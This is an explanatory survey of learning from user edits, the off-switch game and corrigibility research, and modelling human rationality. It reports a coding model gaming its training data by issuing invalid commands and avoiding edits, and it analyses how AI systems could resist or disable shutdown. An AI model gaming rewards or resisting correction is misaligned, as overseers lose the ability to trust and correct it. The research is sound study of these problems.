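If a change is so tedious that people make it half as often in both directions, the ratio in the equation stays the same. But one direction often takes more effort than the other. Deleting a paragraph takes a second and writing one takes minutes, so edit logs from people who avoid effort will make their preference for short texts look stronger than it is.

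For the equation to hold, users must also occasionally make texts worse. If the model sometimes writes the right date and sometimes the wrong one, users who correct the wrong date must also occasionally change the right date to the wrong one. To show that the assumption can hold, Misra and colleagues construct a user who ignores the draft and either produces the best text or picks a text at random. Real editors start from the draft, so how closely they follow the equation is an open question.

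### What each guarantee depends on

For each method, Misra and colleagues prove a bound that gives a number of logged edits sufficient to get close to the ideal policy.

For imitation, the bound depends mainly on how often users reach the best text in a single edit. Let γ be the lowest probability of this for any draft. If the balance equation holds, one round of editing reduces the distance between the model's texts and the ideal ones to at most 1 − γ times its starting value. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), if the distance starts at 0.5, the edited texts are at most 0.05 from the ideal when γ is 0.9, but could still be 0.45 away when γ is 0.1. More data helps the model copy the edited texts more exactly but doesn't bring those texts closer to the ideal.

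Preference training has no such floor, because even a small improvement points in the right direction. It relies on the balance equation and on coverage, which means that the logged pairs must be informative about the texts the trained model might write. The number of edits needed rises steeply if training can move the model far from its starting point.

The bound for learning from cost doesn't rely on the balance equation. It depends on how well the original model's drafts cover the texts the ideal policy would write, and on how complicated the relationship between a text and its edit cost is. The method is attractive when that relationship is simple. However, it trains the model to produce text that people don't edit, and the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study left a good deal of incorrect text unedited.

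### Simulated users with hidden preferences

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced the tasks that Misra and colleagues used to test these predictions. One language model summarises documents or writes emails from notes, and a second simulates a user whose preferences depend on the type of document. For summaries of Wikipedia pages, for example, the user prefers brief bullet points with parallel structure. The writing model receives neither the preferences nor the document's type.

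Gao and colleagues' method, CIPHER, learns from edits without changing the model's weights. After a user makes a substantial edit, it asks a language model to describe the preference that best explains the change. For each new document, it looks up the descriptions from similar documents, merges them and adds the result to the prompt. Users can read and correct the description, which is hardly possible with a reward model.

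Over 200 rounds, CIPHER cut the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Giving the model the true preferences would have cut it by 86% and 94%. Two simpler methods, which inferred a single preference for all documents, led to more editing of summaries than no learning.

As with the delivery robot, CIPHER could behave well without an accurate description of what people wanted. The version that needed the fewest edits to its emails matched its description to the right type of document only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Another version reached 49% but needed more edits.

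Misra and colleagues added a distinction between thorough users, who apply all their preferences in every edit, and partial users, who apply a random subset each time. Both want the same final text, but partial users seldom reach it in one edit. For each type of user, the researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails and trained a small language model on them. They tested each model on 200 new tasks, always with a thorough user. The table shows the average edit distance divided by draft length, a ratio that can exceed 1.

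| Training method | Summaries, thorough | Summaries, partial | Emails, thorough | Emails, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The results for imitation fit the theory. Imitation nearly halved the editing of summaries when it learned from users who edited thoroughly, but barely helped when it learned from users who edited only partially. Preference training did equally well on emails with both types of user, as expected if it doesn't depend on how complete each edit is.

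The evidence that preference training beats imitation with partial users is weaker for summaries than for emails. On summaries, imitation's score of 0.93 had a standard deviation of 0.19 across three runs. When a different language model played the user in testing, the two methods performed about equally on summaries, at 0.77 for imitation and 0.78 for preferences, but preference training still did better on emails.

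The bounds also don't obviously explain why preference training on thorough edits made summaries worse than no training. Misra and colleagues found that models trained this way tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers had to trim the output. The poor score may therefore reflect a defect in the training procedure rather than a problem with treating edits as preferences.

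Training on both objectives together worked best for summaries, but with partial email users it did no better than the untrained model. The last method in the table keeps the imitation, preference and combined models, tries each on new tasks, and increasingly uses whichever has needed the least editing. It was never the best, because it uses weaker models on some tasks while trying them out, but it was never more than 0.16 behind the best method, while imitation was up to 0.58 behind and preference training up to 0.87.

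Misra and colleagues did not test learning from cost, which they found hard to implement. They used simulated users, who never abandon a draft to start again, and left a study with human users to future work.

### Edits by translators and clinicians

The partial users have a real counterpart in professional translation. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) set out to improve a newer model using about 24,000 human-corrected English-to-Hindi translations from an older system. The corrected translations were closer to the old system's output in 55% of cases and to the new model's in only 24%, which suggests that the editors had repaired the drafts without rethinking them.

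Imitating the corrections raised the share of translations that passed all seven quality checks by only 1.8 percentage points. Standard preference training lowered it by 0.4 points, which is within the noise. Dhaipule and colleagues' method raised it by 14.9 points. Their method makes both the draft and the correction less likely, but reduces the draft's likelihood more, while keeping the model close to its own answers. Professional translators confirmed most of the gain on a smaller sample, though they and the automated judge found a drop in accuracy.

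This supports the prediction that partial edits are poor texts to imitate. It is a less direct test of the preference theory, because Misra and colleagues' derivation assumes that the drafts came from the model being trained, whereas these drafts came from its predecessor. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) got their best translations by first training models to imitate human corrections and then training on those corrections as preferences. This agrees with the summarisation result for the two objectives combined.

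When clinicians edit AI-drafted notes, they can add information that the model never had, a problem that the simulations lack. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 patient encounters with such edits. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained something that the model's input did not support. For example, a clinician might add a recent laboratory result. The edit is correct, but a model that imitates it learns to make up laboratory results.

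Real edits of this kind are not public, so Jeong and colleagues trained models on simulated edits based on clinicians' own hospital summaries. Three models trained to imitate the raw edits covered more of what clinicians would write, but were less faithful to the records. One model's accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5. Undoing unsupported edits before training largely avoided this loss and kept much of the improvement in coverage. The filter used to identify unsupported edits matched clinicians' judgments 78% of the time on one model's drafts.

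Real clinicians also differ in how much they correct. In a 2026 survey, *Ambient AI in primary care*, 41% of British general practitioners who used AI note-taking said they corrected nearly all their notes, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. A log of edits can therefore include something like both thorough and partial users.

### Edits to code

Programmers who work with AI agents seldom make the kind of edit that Misra and colleagues study. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 real coding sessions in *SWE-chat*. About 59% of the code that agents wrote survived into the users' saved changes. Users deleted 30%, which is closer to a stop signal than to a correction. The agents rewrote 8%, typically after a user objected, leaving about 3% that users rewrote by hand.

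More of the code survived (65%) in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of it, which Baumann and colleagues note could mean better code or less scrutiny. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports that people made 88% of the later modifications to agents' code, but a later change may reflect a new requirement rather than a fault in the original.

Users of coding agents mostly correct them in words. Baumann and colleagues found that users objected to or interrupted the agent in about half of all turns. Evidence on how well models can learn from such remarks is mixed. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that remarks from chat logs helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) attributes part of the mixed results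 to automated judges. Showing a large model the user's remark raised the share of faults it fixed from 70% to 89%. But when only the answer written with the remark fixed the fault, the judge preferred that answer 34% of the time.

The closest real-world test of learning from how much users edit a model's output comes from Cursor, which trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses to its work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer's edits became 2.28% more likely to persist in the user's code and that dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains came from training on real users' responses, so those responses carry a usable signal.

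Composer also learned to exploit omissions from its training data. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, and Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the data. Later it started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures. They caught the second by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward before Composer almost stopped editing.

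## Whether a system uncertain of its reward keeps accepting corrections

Making corrections inexpensive matters for safety as well as for budgets. One proposal for keeping people in control of AI systems is to build a system that is unsure of its reward function and treats people as better informed. If someone tries to switch it off, that is evidence that its plan was bad, so stopping is the best choice under its own reward function. The system has this reason to stop only while human correction is its best source of information about the reward, taking into account what it loses by waiting for the correction.

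The proposal grew out of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game in which a person and a robot share one reward function that only the person knows. Researchers also call these assistance games. The robot has to learn the reward while it acts, so its possible moves include asking, watching and waiting.

### The value of letting people decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action with reward U, which a person knows and the robot does not. The robot can act at once, which earns U, switch itself off, which earns 0, or defer, by proposing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

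A person who never errs allows the action only when U is positive. Deferring to them is therefore worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. Without asking, the robot can only act or switch off, whichever is better on average. The difference is its incentive to defer:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The expected benefit of letting a person decide whether the robot acts is never negative, because the person allows good actions and blocks bad ones. It is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

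Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average, and deferring to a person who never errs is worth 6. A person who errs 20% of the time blocks a fifth of the good actions and allows a fifth of the bad ones, so deferring to them is worth 4.8 − 1.6 = 3.2, which is still better than acting at once (−2) or switching off (0).

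Deferring benefits the robot because the person's decision depends on U. If a random fault, such as a lightning strike, stopped the robot half the time instead, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

### When asking stops paying

The advantage of deferring shrinks as the robot learns. The second column of figures shows the same options once the robot is 98% sure that the action is good.

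| Option | 60% chance of +10 | 98% chance of +10 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 9.4 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a faultless person | 6 | 9.8 |
| Defer to a person who errs 20% of the time | 3.2 | 7.76 |
| Learn the truth elsewhere at a cost of 1, then decide | 5 | 8.8 |

When the robot is 98% confident, deferring to the fallible person prevents an average loss of 0.32 but blocks an average gain of 1.96. Deferring would be worthwhile only if the person erred less than about 4% of the time. If the person errs 20% of the time, deferring is the best of the first three options only when the robot's confidence is between 33% and 89%.

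Hadfield-Menell's group derives a general formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the gain from decisions that follow the reward, and the second is the loss the robot would expect if the person's decisions were random. With a faultless person and a mean of 10, reducing σ from 10 to 5 reduces the incentive to defer from 0.83 to 0.04.

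A robot that is certain of U has no reason to defer to a human who might make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves, for several models of imperfect choice, that the robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about U.

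A robot that is uncertain of its reward may still do better by learning from another source, such as a record of what the same people chose last month, than by asking a person. In the table's first column, learning the truth elsewhere is worth 5, while deferring to the fallible person is worth 3.2. Information per unit cost, used earlier to allocate labellers' time, also determines whether the robot has any reason to consult the labeller.

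The robot can consult another source without disabling the switch. But if it leaves the switch working, the fallible person will still block a fifth of the good actions, and the plan is worth 3.8. The robot gains 1.2 by disabling the switch first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, since the person is the only source of information in their game.

In this example, the person also gains if the robot ignores them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a related finding by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that when people err, a system that acts on the preferences it infers can serve them better than one that obeys. This is reassuring only if the system has inferred those preferences correctly.

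### Fully updated deference

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argued in *Corrigibility* (2015), before the off-switch game appeared, that uncertainty about the reward would not be enough to make a system corrigible, meaning that it tolerates or assists people's attempts to correct it or turn it off. Their example is a system that maximises people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The system is unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, so it has reason to find out. But it also has reason to resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people, because its uncertainty has no bearing on whether drugging them is right.

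Yudkowsky's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops the general objection. Suppose a system has three equally likely candidate rewards, and each calls for a different outcome. Pursuing the right one scores 100 points and pursuing a wrong one scores nothing, so a guess scores about 33 on average. If the system lets people switch it off, they will pursue the true reward themselves, less skilfully, and score 60, so allowing shutdown is better than guessing.

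However, the system can also stay on, observe people until it knows which candidate is right, and then pursue that one. If observing reduces the reward by 5 points, this plan is worth 95. Once the system has learned all it can from people, it is fully updated and has no further reason to defer. A system that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is still uncertain.

Designers might try to prevent the learning by making the system believe that human behaviour reveals nothing about which candidate is right. Yudkowsky points out that this also removes the system's reason to defer, since it expected people to do better only because their actions tracked the true reward. Uncertainty that no observation could resolve doesn't help either, because the system would average over the remaining candidates and treat the average as a fixed reward function.

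If one of the three candidates is the true reward, a score of 95 is better for people than 60, and they lose nothing when the system stays on. The objection matters when none of the candidates is the true reward. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a system whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People are useful to it only until they tell it the colour.

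### A reward model with the wrong sign

A programming error can produce the same failure. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can take a safe path worth 1 point or a risky path worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky path is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error and gave the robot the formula 2 + 52θ.

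The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ and still treats the person's instructions as evidence. But under its formula the risky path is worth either 2 or 54, both more than the safe path, so no instruction can change its choice. In the 5% of cases where the formula is wrong and θ is 1, the person loses 50 points. This makes the expected value of the whole game negative, whatever the person does.

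Adding a shutdown button on the risky path does not help, because the robot treats the order to shut down as more evidence about θ. Carey then considers several repairs:

- If the programmers hard-code obedience to the button, the person can order the safe path first and shutdown if the robot disobeys. This is worth 0.9 points on average. It fails if the robot can take a route that avoids the button.
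- If the robot gets a large reward for shutting down, the faulty version obeys, but the correct version also shuts down and does no useful work.
- If shutting down earns the robot exactly what it expected from carrying on, it will not pay even a small price to avoid the button. It will still avoid the button for a small gain, for example if it can reuse the button's parts.

The last repair is known as utility indifference. Carey notes that a wrong prior (the robot's initial beliefs about the candidates) can cause the same trouble as a wrong formula. If a robot believes that an action is worth either +10 or +2 when it is really worth −20, the robot can only interpret a press of the switch as a mistake. Missing candidates caused the same problem when someone pushed the delivery robot away from wet paint.

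Checking the model against the person's behaviour catches only some of these errors. Milli's group proposed a safeguard in which the robot obeys for a fixed number of steps, then keeps obeying if its model has predicted the person's orders badly. Carey imagines a robot that classes a better action and a worse one as the same. It predicts every order perfectly, passes the check, and from then on always performs the worse action, so it never shuts down again if shutting down was the better one.

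### Small changes to the game

The result about deferring also depends on features of the game that real applications lack. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) consider a game that lasts more than one round. Suppose there are 100 rounds and the person responds to the robot's first proposal by telling it to switch off. The robot has a second action in mind, with a 10% chance of being worth 1 point per round and a 90% chance of being harmful. If it ignores the order and proposes the second action in the next round, it can expect 9.9 points, compared with none for switching off.

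Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the person say "wait" as well as "switch off", so that an order to switch off implies that no other action is worthwhile. But people find long plans hard to evaluate, which gives the robot more reason to discount their answers. Splitting plans into small steps makes each answer more reliable but requires many more answers. A household robot that asked permission before touching each mug would be useless, so the best policy is sometimes to act without asking.

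They also find the way the robot fails somewhat reassuring. In their examples, a robot that disobeys an order to switch off typically pauses or seeks more information, and is unlikely to take the action the person rejected. That helps if the robot has understood why the person objected, but Carey's faulty robot would continue its risky course of action.

People and the system also each know things that the other does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has some code for deleting files. The person knows which version of the operating system they have, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations of versions are equally likely.

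| Operating system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best by allowing the code on version 2.0 and refusing it on version 1.0, which earns 1 point on average. If the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the average is 1.75. Both players share the correct reward and neither makes mistakes, yet under the best joint policy the assistant acts without asking half the time.

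Garber and colleagues prove that a system never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Giving the person more information can make the system defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the person knows only the first digit of the version number. When the person knows the full number, the two can achieve a higher payoff, but the assistant asks about only one of two kinds of code.

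Communication errors can also make acting without asking the better choice for a system that is fairly confident. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) considers an assistant that may book a hotel for a client named Alice. The assistant treats every value from −10 to 90 as equally likely to be the booking's worth to her. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, while asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if the assistant always hears her answer correctly. Booking without asking is better if the assistant confuses her yes and no more than about 1.2% of the time.

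Neth adds that the argument for deferring assumes the system maximises expected reward and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Under some decision rules that give extra weight to the worst case, a system can reasonably refuse free information because it might be misled. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a realistic system should allow for errors in its own updating.

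### Keeping the uncertainty wide

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reports an exchange in which Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, answered Yudkowsky. Russell argues that a system becomes certain of a terrible reward function only if its designers gave every other possibility a probability of zero. With a weak prior over many candidates, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Staying on to observe is also an action, so if it might do harm, the system has a reason to ask about that too. Russell adds that the prior does not have to contain the exact true reward function. If the learned one gives people 99.9% of what they could have had, they are probably still far better off than without the system.

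Yudkowsky replies that a system stops exploring well before it is certain, once further information is no longer worth the effort of getting it, as in Bıyık and colleagues' stopping rule. For any learning rule that anyone currently knows how to write, he expects the average of the candidate reward functions remaining at that point to be far from what people want. The disagreement is largely about whether a system could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Carey's sign-error example shows how this could happen even with a wide prior over θ, because the designers did not treat the formula itself as uncertain.

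Designers could also keep a system more uncertain than its evidence warrants, but it would then produce less value. If the robot acts as though the good outcome had a probability of 60% when the evidence supports 98%, it will defer to the fallible person and earn 7.76 instead of 9.4. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces this value more when the robot has more actions to choose from.

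Wide uncertainty therefore protects people only if the candidates include something close to the true reward and human answers stay worth their cost.

### Treating people as the authority

A surgeon must respect a patient's refusal of an operation, even when certain that the operation would help. Designers could likewise treat a stop signal as a decision that the system must respect, whatever the signal reveals about the reward. The robot that is 98% sure would then wait for the fallible person and lose an average of 1.64 points by doing so. Its obedience would no longer depend on its estimate of how often people err.

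One way to implement this is a penalty for acting without approval. In the example, any penalty above 1.64 is enough. But if the stakes were a hundred times higher, the penalty would have to exceed 164, so a fixed penalty fails when the system has the most to gain from disobeying. Soares and colleagues also object that a penalty for deception leaves the system with an incentive to look for ways to influence people that the designers' definition of deception does not cover. They argue that it is unwise to build a system that would resist correction if it found a way, even if the designers expect the search to fail.

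The designers also have to specify whose decisions count and when, as the toddler in the car shows. For this reason, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the requirement relative to particular circumstances. It also allows a system to encourage people to shut it down, for instance when its own actions would lead to a catastrophe. Treating people as the authority thus assumes that designers can identify genuine human decisions and exclude those the system obtained by manipulation, and it requires the system to follow people's decisions even when they are mistaken.

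### Building in acceptance separately

Designers could instead leave the task unchanged and add a separate part of the system that accepts correction. Carey favours a small shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. It is hard to keep the rest of the system from working against this module. Soares and colleagues show why a simple reward for shutting down fails. If finishing a task earns 10 points, a system that earns 2 for shutting down gains by keeping people away from the shutdown button, while one that earns 15 gains by provoking them to press it.

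Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives a construction that takes an existing goal and produces a version that accepts updates, including shutdown. It works in four steps:

1. Alongside every action, the system can refuse any update at no cost. It therefore has no reason to spend resources on preventing updates in other ways.
2. The system predicts how much total reward each action would lead to under the original goal if it refused updates.
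3. The system receives that prediction as an immediate reward for the action, whether or not it refuses. It ignores all later rewards, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for the future.
4. The system receives a small bonus, δ, for accepting updates.

Written as a formula, the new reward is

new reward = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if the system accepts updates

where Q is the predicted total reward for taking action a in situation s. Suppose a task is worth 10, unplugging the off switch costs 1, δ is 0.1, and people will switch the system off half the time if they can.

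| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task, accept updates | 5 | 10.1 |
| Unplug the switch first, refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch first, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

The system does best by refusing updates under the original goal, but under the transformed goal it accepts them and still does the task in the same way. Hudson proves that this holds for any goal that does not value preventing updates for its own sake, and that the system performs equally well until an update arrives. The proof of equal performance assumes that the rest of the world responds to the system's actions in the same way under either goal.

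This answers the objection about fully updated deference, because the bonus for accepting does not depend on what the system still has to learn. The bonus would also apply to Carey's robot with the wrong sign. However, the transformation penalises unplugging the switch only because unplugging loses points. If the robot could use the switch's parts for something worth 2 points, unplugging would be worth 11 in the second step, and the robot would prefer it even under the transformed goal. Hudson therefore advises designers to ensure that disrupting the channel for updates lowers the system's reward.

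The construction also assumes that training produces the transformed goal. If training leaves the system with the original goal, the designers have given it a way to refuse correction without penalty. Hudson tested the method in two small grid worlds, neither of which involved a language model. In the first, the agent was supposed to disable unauthorised shutdown signals but leave authorised ones alone. The agent with the transformed goal usually did so, while agents trained in four other ways almost never did. In the second, an authorised update taught the agent to pick only ripe fruit. The agent with the transformed goal stayed closest to the intended behaviour, although a large reward for receiving updates also worked well.

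A system that accepts every update can still do permanent damage before one arrives. Hudson also points out that people may be unable to specify a better goal for a task they can't understand, or unwilling to shut down a system that much of society depends on.

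## The rationality coefficient

In the off-switch example, the robot had to know how often the person errs to tell whether deferring was worthwhile. A learner needs the same estimate to interpret any label, and in the Boltzmann model that estimate is β. Designers seldom measure β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that earlier researchers mostly set it to 1 or used one fixed value for every kind of feedback. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) still gives all labellers a noise level of 1 for simplicity.

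### How far one label moves the learner

The delivery robot again considers two candidate rewards, w2 = −1 and w2 = −0.5, with w1 = 1 in both. This time the second is true, so the person prefers the straight route to the usual way round by 1 point. The robot initially assigns each candidate a 50% probability, then sees the person choose once between those two routes.

| β the robot assumes | Belief in the truth after a correct choice | Belief in the truth after a mistake |
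|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 46% |
| 1 | 86% | 23% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 4.5% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 0.005% |

The robot would ignore the label if β were 0, but at β = 10 it treats a single label as conclusive, even if the person pressed the wrong key.

### Reliability and strength of preference look alike

In the earlier example, halving β cancelled out a doubling of the robot's weights because β appears in the Boltzmann formula only multiplied by the reward. Only the product of the two can therefore be inferred from choices.

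With one labeller, an error in the scale of the learned reward is often harmless, because it doesn't change how the routes rank. It matters when the designer combines the reward with something on a fixed scale, such as the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point. If the learned scores are twice too large, the same penalty restrains the model half as much.

The choice of β matters more with two labellers. Suppose one picks the corner route over the usual one 73% of the time and the other picks it 88% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 for both will infer that the second labeller cares twice as much, while one that assumes they share a reward function will infer that the second is twice as reliable. Both explanations fit the labels equally well. If the designer later adds up the two labellers' rewards, the first assumption gives the second labeller's wishes double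 weight.

Larger rewards can also make a person look more rational. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated a person with a fixed β in a grid with two prizes. When both prizes were worth 4 instead of 1, the person's behaviour was closer to optimal, even though their decision-making had not changed.

β is easier to compare across different kinds of feedback from the same person, because the reward behind them is the same. If the product of β and the reward's scale is 2 in someone's comparisons and 0.5 in their demonstrations, their comparisons have four times the β, whatever the scale of the reward. A learner that assumes β = 1 for both cannot fit both, so it will compromise by giving the demonstrations too much weight and the comparisons too little.

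### Why it is safer to underestimate people

Ghosal and colleagues give three propositions about a learner that assumes the wrong β.

According to the first, if the person never errs, the true reward function is among those that fit their choice best, whatever β the learner assumes, but this is too strong. Someone whose true carpet weight is −1 prefers the usual way round to the straight route, and with β = 1 the true weight gives that choice a probability of 88%. A carpet weight of −2 would raise the probability above 99.9%, so it fits better than the true weight. With two options, though, the true reward function always gives a faultless person's choice a probability of at least 50%, because they pick the option with the higher true reward.

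The second proposition is that the learner becomes more confident as its assumed β rises, until it treats the person's choice as a hard constraint.

The third concerns mistakes. Suppose the person chooses c when c* would have been better under the true reward r*. The denominator of the Boltzmann formula is a sum of positive terms, one of which belongs to c*. Dropping the others can only make the fraction larger, so

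P(c | r*) ≤ exp(β · r*(c)) / exp(β · r*(c*)) = exp(−β · (r*(c*) − r*(c)))

The probability of a mistake under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. For a mistake that loses 1 point of reward, it is at most 37% with β = 1, 5% with β = 3 and 0.005% with β = 10. Raising β can at most double the probability of a correct choice between two options, from 50% to 100%. This is why Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who cannot measure β to err on the low side.

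The same pattern appeared in their simulations, where the learner had to infer the point values of four tile colours in a 10-by-10 grid from five demonstrations, comparisons or stop signals. When simulated people were noisier than the assumed β of 1, the learned rewards led to much worse behaviour than rewards learned with the correct β. When people were more reliable than assumed, so that the assumed β was too low, behaviour was barely worse, although the learned point values were further from the true ones.

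### Measuring β

Ghosal and colleagues add a calibration round to measure β. They give the person a reward function, ask for feedback as if that function were the person's own, and choose the β that makes this feedback most probable. The feedback depends on the product of β and the reward, so when the reward is known, β is the only unknown. If one route is worth 2 points more than another and the person picks it 73% of the time, β is ln(0.73/0.27) / 2, or about 0.5.

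The researchers estimated β from four known reward functions, with five pieces of feedback for each. The estimate worked almost as well as the true β when the simulated people were Boltzmann-rational. To use it for an unknown reward function, they assumed that all reward functions have the same overall size. This assumption fixes the scale by convention, and it would hide a real difference between someone who cares a lot about carpets and someone who barely cares.

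They then simulated people who made systematic mistakes. Myopic people discounted the future too steeply, extremal people attended mainly to the most intense moment of a trajectory, and optimistic people overrated the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β to demonstrations reduced regret for the myopic and extremal people. For people with both biases, regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases, on a scale where random behaviour scores 1.

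Fitting β did not help with optimistic demonstrators. The best-fitting value varied from one reward function to the next, so a value measured on known rewards did not transfer to others. When the optimism was extreme, no Boltzmann model described the behaviour well. When myopia was severe, the Boltzmann model fitted closely, but about equally well under every candidate reward, so the demonstrations could not identify the true one.

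Seven people took part in a user study with the same kind of grid. Each gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons across five reward functions, which the researchers had explained to them. To make the demonstrations hard, the game advanced six steps a second, and the marker kept sliding in its last direction if nobody pressed a key. For the comparisons, people had unlimited time and a count of the tiles each path crossed. The researchers fitted β on four of the reward functions and tested it on the fifth.

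Using the fitted values of β instead of β = 1 significantly improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not from comparisons (p = 0.34), which people had answered almost perfectly. The improvement was clearest when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). These results come from 35 trials with only seven people, all pursuing points that someone else had assigned. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to get people to adopt a known reward function in other settings.

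### Which feedback suits which person

A learner that chooses queries uses the rationality coefficient β twice, first to decide what to ask and then to interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative feedback from reliable people and comparisons the most informative from unreliable people, even when both types of feedback had the same β.

In a hypothetical example, someone wants a robot to leave a parcel at one of four desks, and the robot assigns each desk the same probability of being the right one. It could also leave the parcel in 16 other places. The right desk has a reward of 1 and every other place has a reward of 0. The person gives a demonstration by choosing among all 20 places, and a comparison by choosing between two of the four desks.

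| Person's β | Demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 5 | 1.65 bits | 0.47 bits |

With β = 5, the person takes the parcel to the right desk 89% of the time, so their choice nearly settles which desk is right. With β = 1, they take it to one of the 16 irrelevant places 74% of the time, and the robot then learns nothing. Asking them to compare two desks removes those places as options, but half the time neither desk is the right one.

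With an unreliable demonstrator, it may be better to skip demonstrations altogether, which qualifies Bıyık and colleagues' result that demonstrations should come before comparisons. In one of Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, people were 100 times as reliable at comparisons as at demonstrations, and using the correct β to choose queries mattered more than using it to interpret the answers. Using it to interpret the answers mattered more when demonstrations were the most reliable kind of feedback and the learner overestimated the reliability of every kind.

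Ghosal and colleagues did not account for how long each query takes. In the desk example with β = 1, a comparison carries about 1.8 times as much information as a demonstration, so a demonstration would be the better use of time if it took less than 56% as long as the comparison. That can happen, since Koppol and colleagues' participants took less time to fly a spacecraft than to choose between two videos.

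### Why some mistakes are useful

Mistakes can reveal the size of a preference, as they did in Skalse and colleagues' comparisons. In a simple proof by Chan and colleagues, a person can either take an action worth θ > 0 or do nothing and get 0. A perfectly rational person always takes the action, so watching them reveals nothing about θ. A Boltzmann-rational person does nothing with probability 1 / (1 + exp(βθ)). This probability is different for every θ, so anyone who knows β and the exact error rate can calculate θ.

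With β = 1, the person errs 4.7% of the time if θ is 3 and 1.8% of the time if θ is 4. A learner would need roughly 200 choices to favour the right value of θ by 20 to 1.

Other kinds of irrationality can also help identify a reward function. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers merging into a lane, giving them one of four possible weights on keeping up speed. Drivers who planned far ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so their driving revealed almost nothing about the weight. Short-sighted drivers swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so their behaviour provided about half the information needed to identify the weight.

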